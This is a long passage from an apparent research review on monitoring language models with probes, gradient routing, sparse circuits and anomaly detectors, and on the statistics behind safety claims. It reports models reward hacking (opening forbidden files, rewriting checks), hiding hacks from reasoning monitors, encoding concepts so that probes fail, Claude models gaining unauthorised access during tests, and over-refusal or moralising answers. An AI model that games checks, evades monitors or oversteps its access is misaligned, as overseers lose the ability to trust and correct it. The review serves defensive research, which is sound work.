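Frequent refitting can push a network towards such a code. Fel and colleagues trained a small residual network on a task where the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. At regular intervals during training, they found the feature's current direction and projected it out. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time, and each new projection cut accuracy to about 50%. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the variation in the feature, but a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly. Accuracy immediately after a new projection was still 80%, so the network was using the feature as much as before.

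No particular refitting interval is safe. In a second version of the experiment, refitting every 20 steps produced the nonlinear code in all five runs. The code can develop from products of the two features, which are already present in an untrained layer of neurons that reads both. Training strengthens these products, and later layers learn to decode them. When the researchers removed the nonlinear block above the projection, the network could not decode the products, and its accuracy fell to chance.

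Calling a concept "still monitorable" after training therefore means little unless we specify what kind of monitor can read it. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each allowing more of the original monitor to change than the one before.

| Level | Monitor used after training | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe, unchanged | A concept that the original weights still separate |
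| 2 | New linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | New nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept stored in products or other nonlinear forms |
| 4 | New probe at another layer | A concept that other layers hold in a readable form |
| 5 | Separate model that reads the input or output | Signs of the concept in the text |

An alarm already in service is at level 1. Success at level 2 shows that an engineer could build a working replacement, but the installed alarm may still miss almost everything. Level 5 gives no evidence about the monitored model's own activations.

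### A model that could cheat

In the clearest test on a language model, Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gave only a range containing the target. The researchers instructed the model not to open a second file, which contained the exact target. The model could earn full reward either by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

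Ordinary training taught the model to cheat, raising the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward, having fitted the probe to the original model's permitted and forbidden file requests. This changed the model's behaviour as well as its activations. Cheating almost disappeared, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. On chess puzzles, which were not part of its training, it opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4% of cases, compared with 30% before training.

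Training also made the original probe less accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on cheating and honest cases and is 0.5 for guessing, started at 0.98. By update 150, it had fallen to 0.57 when gradients passed through the probe's score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

Blocking the gradients therefore only partly protected the probe. A fall from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 means the average error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%, which could easily make an alarm unusable. When gradients passed through the original probe, it became nearly useless in a model that had stopped cheating, so a broken probe is not evidence that a model is still cheating.

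### Harmful answers and the path of the gradient

The same researchers studied harmful answers in two chat models: Mistral, with 7 billion weights, and an 8-billion-weight version of Llama whose refusals had been disabled. The original probe's AUROC started at 0.87. When gradients passed through the probe used in training, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it as they went. A new linear probe recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers used the same probe only as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

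Because these methods differ in several ways, Fel and colleagues also isolated the gradient's effect. They started with a method that scored answers on a frozen copy of the model, then added a penalty whose gradient passed through the original probe. The penalty lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. This is good evidence that the direct gradient causes the drop, although the harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

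After longer training, 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. Moving the monitor to another layer would not have helped, because the original probes from about the sixth layer onwards had also lost accuracy. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without any penalty, so there was little sign that the information had been hidden in a nonlinear form.

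Engineers can't reliably detect the damage by checking whether the concept's direction has moved. In one run, the average difference between harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50°, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. Suppose the difference was (1, 0) before training and (1, 1.2) afterwards. The direction has turned by 50°, but the average scores from a probe with weights (1, 0) still differ by 1 between the two kinds of answer. If the spread along the first axis is unchanged, the probe works as well as before.

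Scoring answers on a frozen copy protected the original probe fairly well and reduced harmful answers more than training through the probe did. On a benchmark scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 with the frozen copy, and to between 0.16 and 0.19 with training through the probe. The frozen-copy method also led to more refusals of harmless requests, at 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10%. In long runs, the answers deteriorated into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well. The model could not change the activations that set its reward, so training favoured text that the copy misjudged.

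### Frozen probes, updated probes and preference pairs

The method that passes gradients through the probe comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), a study at ETH Zurich. Libon and colleagues used probes as the only signal for making a model safer and added a term that kept its answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. They compared frozen probes with probes updated after every change to the model.

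Frozen probes failed as critics predict. The probe loss fell to zero, meaning the model's activations had crossed to the safe side of the boundary, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the same benchmark scale. Updating the probes substantially reduced harmfulness. In a test on dishonesty with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, a single updated linear probe raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to 63%, and a set of them raised it to 75%.

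Updating the probe works because it makes changing the behaviour the more reliable way to lower the loss. In the earlier example, shifting the activations so that a compliant answer scored 0.8 lowered the loss without changing what the model did. If the researchers then refit the probe, the compliant answer scores highly again and the loss goes back up.

A probe score penalises signs of harm but doesn't specify what a good answer is, so the new behaviour was not always what a developer would want. The harmlessness models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often changed the subject or produced placeholder text. Asked for bomb-making instructions, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text.

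Linear probes newly fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. Libon and colleagues say that monitorability survives in this sense, which is level 2 in the table above. When Fel and colleagues applied the original probe to models trained by this method, its AUROC was only 0.64 for the Mistral model they selected and 0.52 for the Llama model. The two studies' findings are consistent, but a developer who read only the first study's title could wrongly keep using a probe fitted before training.

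In an earlier paper, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) reduced toxic replies in Gemma-3-1B and tried two ways of using a probe in training. In preference training, the model generated five replies to each toxic comment, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate a collection of toxic comments, with a penalty whose gradients passed through the probe.

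Preference training lowered the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14% or 15% and left the probes used in training with an AUROC of 0.977 to 0.987. Supervised training with a penalty left them with an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. The penalty's benefit was also slight, since toxic replies rose to 35% with it and 38% without it.

| Behaviour and measure | Original probe, gradients through score | Original probe, no such gradients | Refitted probe, after gradients through score |
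|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (balanced accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Toxic replies (AUROC) | 0.94–0.96 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |

The toxicity results agree with the others, but they are weak evidence on their own because they come from one run of each method, the differences are small, and the two methods used different training data. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe reads, since it has to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. A simpler explanation is that the probe only labelled the replies, so no gradient could pass through it. But that doesn't explain why refitted probes scored only 0.770 when a separate text classifier chose the pairs, even though no probe was used in that training.

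### How far refitting restores assurance

In nearly all these experiments on language models, a new linear probe could recover what the old one had lost. This gives developers a way to repair a monitor, but it doesn't assure them that the monitor is working.

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, but they need not be new. A developer can run stored texts through the changed model and fit a probe to the resulting activations. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes this way throughout training, using the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. The method takes little effort, but it tests whether the new model's activations distinguish old examples of misbehaviour. In the arithmetic game, those examples came from the original model. The trained model hardly ever cheated, so the 0.97 does not show that a refitted probe would catch the cheating that remained. If training has shifted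 the remaining unsafe cases towards an unfamiliar route, the stored texts may contain no examples of it. For deception, there may be too few confirmed cases to fit a probe at all.

Someone also has to suspect that the old probe has failed. After a model is trained against a probe, the probe raises fewer alarms whether the model's behaviour has improved or the probe has stopped working. A developer who hoped for better behaviour will find it easy to accept fewer alarms as proof of success.

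Google saw a similar effect with text instead of activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

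If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones increased from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

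Such penalties do not always do this much damage. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passed a monitor could improve its behaviour when the optimisation was light, but stronger optimisation taught models to hide their intentions. OpenAI also reported that it had accidentally graded written reasoning during training, and presented evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with that analysis. Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models trained on the affected reasoning could inherit the problem.

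Rerunning the original probe's tests after every weight change, as for ordinary fine-tuning, would have exposed the failures in both the arithmetic game and the harmfulness experiments. In both, a new probe could easily tell the examples apart, but the old one could not. Rerunning the tests also distinguishes a broken probe from improved behaviour, which a developer has to measure separately by checking what the model does.

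A refitted probe is still limited by how well the representation separates safe from harmful answers. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 before training would catch about 23% of harmful answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. After training, the same probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, would catch between 2% and 3%, and a refitted one, with an AUROC of 0.85, would catch about 19%. Refitting recovers most of the loss, but the monitor in this example was too weak to assure much even before training.

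Keeping some probes out of training, another common suggestion, offers only limited protection. In the supervised toxicity experiment, the probes that Wehner and Fritz held back scored 0.943 to 0.947, no better than the probes they trained against. Probes at other layers also failed in the harmfulness experiment. A second probe on the same concept is therefore not an independent check, because a change that defeats one may defeat both. Researchers have also shown that models can be deliberately trained to evade activation monitors.

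Developers can create optimization pressure against a probe without including it in a loss. Fel and colleagues point out that adjusting rewards or training settings in response to observed hacks has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, of which 60 behave well and 40 misbehave, and the probe fails to detect 10 of the 40. If the developer discards every version the probe flags, 70 remain, including the 10 that misbehave undetected. The developer then can't use the same probe as evidence that the chosen version is safe.

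All the experiments above used probes that read a whole layer. A monitor on a few neurons would probably be more fragile, because the concept only has to leave those neurons to escape detection. In the two-unit example, a monitor on the second unit of h would read zero while the first unit carried the concept back into the output. Refitting the monitor's threshold would not help, so the engineer would have to monitor a different unit. Finding that unit would require reading the rest of the layer, which a narrow monitor was meant to avoid.

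## Designs that localise a behaviour or flag an unusual route

A narrow monitor normally has to work with whatever structure training produced. Some researchers instead try to train a model so that a capability depends on a part they picked in advance. If the model can't use the capability without that part, every route passes through it, and an engineer doesn't have to search for backups. Others accept the model as it is and look for answers that it produced in an unusual way.

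### Choosing where a model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which examples. In ordinary training, the error on an example changes every weight that contributed to it. Gradient routing leaves the model's predictions alone but multiplies the gradients by a mask m, which the developer sets for each kind of example. A neuron with activation a passes on

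m × a + (1 − m) × (a, treated as a constant).

The two terms always sum to a, so m doesn't affect the output, but the slope with respect to a is m. If m is 1, the example updates the weights that feed the neuron as usual, and if m is 0 it doesn't update them.

To localise a capability, Cloud and colleagues add spare neurons to some layers and train on all the data. On text about the chosen topic, a mask stops or slows learning in the original parts of those layers, so most of the learning happens in the spare neurons. After training, they delete the spare neurons and fine-tune briefly to repair the damage this causes.

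The labels can be much narrower than the capability. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, but that entry also came to align with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once a region has useful features for a topic, those features also help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

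A larger test shows that the separation can be imprecise. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "DNA" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The loss increase was larger on biology only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text and some retraining on two of the biology texts. It was then 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web pages, relative to the original model.

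Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in such a region could also reveal when a model is using the capability. Their experiments delete or steer the region but don't measure how well an alarm based on it would work. The damage to ordinary text means that the model also relied on the region for harmless material, which would trigger false alarms.

### How much escapes the module

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the method in two ways. The original mask blocks learning in the weights that feed a neuron but not in those that carry its output onwards, so some knowledge gets into the rest of the network. The new version blocks the weight updates directly. It also trains the rest of the network without the module.

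| Training text | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Whole network | Module only |
| Labelled as other topics | Everything except the module | Everything except the module |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

To measure what escapes, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted capability. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

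leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. In a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the researchers routed biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Relearning biology after the deletion took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology by a conventional method relearned it in 50 steps. The new method reduced computing efficiency by about 5% to 6%.

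A monitor on the module needs leakage to be low, so that the rest of the network can do little of the task alone. But these figures are averages over many tokens, and a few dangerous facts could leak into the rest of the network without changing them much. A user could also bypass the module by supplying the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as models trained on filtered data are.

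*Memorization Sinks* (2025), which used gradient masks to confine memorised text to chosen neurons, had less encouraging results than *Beyond Data Filtering*. Its model performed worse than a standard one even before any neurons were removed, and removing the memorisation neurons did more damage the longer the model was trained.

If a developer can delete a dangerous capability, deleting it gives more assurance than an alarm, because there is no threshold to set and no use of the capability to miss. An alarm makes sense where some users need the capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with a model that has a shared core and separate modules for different kinds of sensitive knowledge. The developer switches the modules on or off for each user. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, one such model roughly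 matched several models, each trained without one kind of data. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied it to its production models.

### Putting reward hacks in a removable part

Gradient routing can also use an imperfect monitor in training without rewarding the model for evading it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two sets of new neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flags an attempt as a reward hack, training updates only the discard set. Otherwise it updates both. The model also trains part of the time with the discard set switched off, so that it can work without it. While both sets are switched on, the monitor does not affect the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding a hack from it.

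The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game in which the model also had to return the code that checks its answer. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the check, or by solving an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the check and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, it replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts during training, but after the researchers deleted the discard set, it almost never cheated in any way. The share of problems it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. With the same two sets of neurons but no routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after deletion.

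This result does not show that the discard set captured hacks the monitor had missed. The model was already earning full reward by replacing the check, so the other kinds of cheating never became common in training. Better evidence comes from six much simpler tasks with a model of 135 million weights. In one of them, the reward favoured answers with words such as "actually" or "indeed", and the monitor missed "indeed". In some of these tasks the model kept producing hacks the monitor could not detect throughout training, yet deleting the discard set removed most of them. The monitor had some influence on the reward here, because the researchers penalised flagged hacks when training the model with the discard set switched off.

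Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained reward hacking, with labels on only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to cheat, the model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods produced so few hacks that the test could hardly distinguish the methods. Each method had only one training run.

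The method can fail if hacking replaces honest attempts, leaving nothing good to learn from, or if useful skills end up in the discard set. It also fails if what the discard set learns from detected hacks applies too little to undetected ones. The remaining neurons then learn the undetected hacks, so neither deleting nor monitoring the discard set would help.

### Models with almost no connections

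Gradient routing requires the developer to name the capability in advance. A more general approach makes the whole network simple enough that any behaviour has a small, visible mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, the network can't easily spread a computation across many neurons.

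The models were tested on 20 small tasks in Python code, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

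The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating all the parts in them and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely, so no backup made up for the loss. A narrow monitor's designers would want to see this kind of joint ablation, although the tasks are far simpler than any safety behaviour. Some redundancy remained in a circuit that counts brackets, where the researchers had to merge a few duplicate parts by hand.

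The bracket circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. If two opening brackets each give a signal of 1, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens and 0.02 after 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would lose track of the nesting in long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An engineer who monitored this signal would know in advance that it fades with length.

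Even in a small circuit, a part can have more than one job. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, but the circuit uses 9 of them, and only some of the parts kept the same meaning across all the training data. Still, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the surviving weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

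For a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits easier to read but makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best conventional ones. They have also begun to train sparse models as readable stand-ins for existing dense ones, with layers that translate between the two. A monitor built on a stand-in would depend on that translation being accurate on unsafe inputs, including those absent from both models' training data.

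### Flagging an unusual mechanism

In mechanistic anomaly detection, an engineer records the activations that accompany trusted answers, then flags any answer whose activations don't fit the pattern. The method requires no special training of the model and no examples of the unsafe behaviour. In principle it could catch a route that nobody has found, provided the trusted answers did not use it.

A common measure of fit is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the average activation vector on trusted cases and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new vector h is

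D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose two neurons each have an average activation of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted cases, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Activations of (1, 1) give a distance of about 1, which is ordinary. Activations of (1, −1) give about 4.5, because the two neurons rarely move this far in opposite directions. A tripwire on either neuron alone would not flag the second pair, because each activation is only one standard deviation from its average.

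Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two groups apart on harder questions with new names.

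| Task | Average AUROC, Mistral | Average AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but were often no better than guessing on other tasks. Some of them failed because Llama had not learned the faulty rule on certain tasks, which left little to detect. That does not explain the failure on sentiment, where switching the name did change the answers. Across tasks, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 15% of the faulty answers on Mistral and 8% on Llama at a false alarm rate of 1%.

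Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors recognise a mechanism. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, apparently because the activations revealed the name. The detectors also separated the two groups about equally well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. A detector should do this if it recognises the faulty rule at work, but it would also do so if it recognised the type of name.

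Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector based on estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the answer, which reflect more directly how the model produced it. This detector did worse overall than those using activations alone, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where they failed. Simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

In use, the main problem is likely to be false alarms on new but harmless questions, which AUROC doesn't measure. The normal and faulty test questions were all harder than the trusted ones, so a detector could rank every faulty question above every normal one and still score them all as unusual. Suppose trusted scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If new but harmless questions raise the average score by 1,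 the rate rises to 9%, and an increase of 2 raises it to 37%. Johnston and colleagues don't report false alarm rates at a fixed threshold, so the size of this effect in their models is unknown.

Adding more trusted examples would reduce these alarms but would also widen what counts as normal. The method alone can't establish whether a new mechanism is dangerous, and models use different components for harmless variants of one task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, such as in choosing cases for review, but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

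### Spreading a safeguard

These designs try to reduce redundancy or detect its effects, but other researchers add it on purpose. They worry that refusal can depend on so few components that damaging them removes it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, used dropout, which was once suspected of producing the backup heads in GPT-2. They trained four chat models on safe responses to 256 harmful instructions while switching off a random half of the attention heads, so that refusal could not depend on a few of them. They also trained the models on harmless instructions with all heads active, to preserve their other abilities.

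After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers removed the heads most involved in refusal. Under four kinds of attack with manipulative prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from between 38% and 100% to at most 2% in three of the models, but was still 21% for one attack in Qwen2-7B. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous barely changed, rising from 79% to 81% in Llama-2 and falling slightly in the others. These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't separate the benefit of dropout from that of the extra safety training.

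*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests while selected neurons are switched off. It fits a linear probe at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then zeroes the 5% of neurons with the largest weights for harm. It fits new probes every 200 training steps because other neurons begin to carry the signal. SafeNeuron (2026) instead selects the neurons once and freezes them while the rest of the model learns to refuse. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely when its main safety neurons were suppressed.

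| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

When Gao, Quan and colleagues chose the neurons only once instead of refitting the probes, and kept the rest of their method, the figure for Llama rose from 4% to 29%. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks used for fine-tuning fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Those tasks don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of excessive refusal.

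The paper also proves that the training lowers an upper bound on the success of attacks on neurons. The proof assumes that each of s safety neurons is independently exploitable with probability α, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − α)^s.

With α = 0.1, the upper bound is 88% for 20 neurons and 19% for two. Independence is doubtful because the critical neurons in two Llama models had almost no effect until all four were switched off together. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't necessarily lower the actual rate, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

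### Spreading refusal while localising a capability

A developer might want to confine dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of virology, to one module where it is easier to monitor or remove, and to spread refusal across the rest of the network so that it is more likely to survive damage. One model could in principle do both, because these aims concern different functions.

The functions may overlap, however, because a model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it. A module for virology would probably be active on dangerous questions about viruses, so NeuronGuard's probes might select its neurons and switch them off. The training would then teach the rest of the network to recognise such questions without the module. Recognising them takes less knowledge than answering them, but the rest of the network could still learn some virology this way.

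None of these experiments combined the two approaches. A developer who combined them could delete the module after the refusal training, then measure how well the model still performs the dangerous task and how quickly it relearns the task. If the model performed better than it did on the same test before the refusal training, part of the capability would have moved outside the module. The developer would also need to check any monitor on refusal, because training to spread refusal changes which components carry it.

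## From detection rates to a safety claim

Testing any design produces a count, such as no misses in 300 unsafe cases, but a safety claim is about cases that nobody has tested yet. Inferring the claim from the count takes a little statistics and several assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of unsafe cases, and testers draw n cases independently from the kind that will occur in use. The monitor catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

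(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if 300 cases produce no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1% at 95% confidence. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a miss, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence.

To pass such a test reliably, a monitor needs a miss rate well below the bound being tested. A monitor that misses exactly 1 case in 10,000 has a 95% chance of missing at least one of the 30,000. To have a 90% chance of missing none, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 285,000. Testers can plan to allow one miss, but they then need about 47,000 cases for the same bound, and they have to fix that number in advance instead of adding cases after a bad result.

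Existing tests of agent misconduct are far smaller. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, the agent carried out the planted instruction in 38 cases. If a monitor had caught all 38, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been 7.6%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases beforehand and therefore labelled the evidence insufficient.

### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

Real incidents are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

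If a monitor had succeeded in all four tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 53%. Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes the tests are independent, and the same outside partner built all four.

Developers can write or stage unsafe cases instead, but the number of cases then overstates the evidence. Suppose a team rewords 300 scenarios in 100 ways each to get 30,000 cases. If the monitor catches or misses all versions of a scenario together, the team has only 300 independent cases and a bound of 1%.

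Staged cases may also fail to represent real ones, partly because models can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The National Academies describe a similar problem with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Engineers estimate a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar examples they already have, but they cannot check before deployment whether those examples represent future ones. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the test data, which at least prevents the designers' blind spots from automatically carrying over into it.

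Even a very large test can underestimate the monitor's miss rate if it leaves out a small share of unsafe cases. For example, the monitor might miss at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe cases on the tested routes. If 0.1% of unsafe cases take an untested route and the monitor misses them all, the total miss rate could be about 11 in 10,000.

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because of a gap of this kind. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, but the automated search that selected them had overlooked another set, which contained the incident. A better score threshold would not have helped, because nobody had scanned that set.

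### False alarms for a rare behaviour

The miss rate depends on the threshold, so a bound on it holds only for the threshold that the developer will use. For a rare behaviour, false alarms largely determine which thresholds are affordable. Let π be the share of cases that are unsafe, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. Then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − π) / [(1 − m)π].

The table applies this to 100 million tasks, of which 100 are unsafe. The scores of safe and unsafe tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.983.

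| False alarm rate | Unsafe tasks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 1,000,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.01% | 24 | 10,000 | 420 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 97 |

A team that could review 1,000 alarms would catch 10 of the 100 unsafe tasks. This monitor would have to flag 76% of safe tasks to miss only 1 unsafe task in 10,000. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, so an engineer has to measure these rates.

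Anthropic's larger search shows one way to cope, which is to filter in stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. That is 2.3 million transcripts for each incident. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. If Claude had wrongly passed one in a thousand to human reviewers, they would have had 9,200 harmless transcripts to read.

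The first stage searched for signs of internet access rather than misconduct, because this kind of incident could not have happened without that access. It could therefore miss an incident only if the transcript contained no recognisable sign of access. That is easier to defend than a claim that a probe recognises every form of bad intent. However, Anthropic ran the search after the fact, when it could review millions of transcripts, whereas a tripwire that blocks answers has to be selective immediately.

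Even a weak monitor can support a useful claim about how often unsafe behaviour occurs. If it catches half of all unsafe cases, and reviewers find no true alarms in a million independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on the frequency is about 3/(0.5 × 1,000,000), or 6 in a million. This bound holds only if the monitor catches at least half of the unsafe cases that occur in use, including kinds its designers have not seen.

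### Monitors that fail together

A second monitor lowers the miss rate only if it catches unsafe cases that the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10% of unsafe cases, the pair will miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss the same cases.

Monitors can fail together without sharing any parts, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 80% of unsafe cases are easy and each monitor misses 2% of those, while 20% are hard and each misses 42%. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will miss

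0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² ≈ 3.6%.

With three such monitors, the figure is 1.5%, about 15 times the 0.1% you would get by multiplying the overall rates. Almost all the remaining misses are hard cases.

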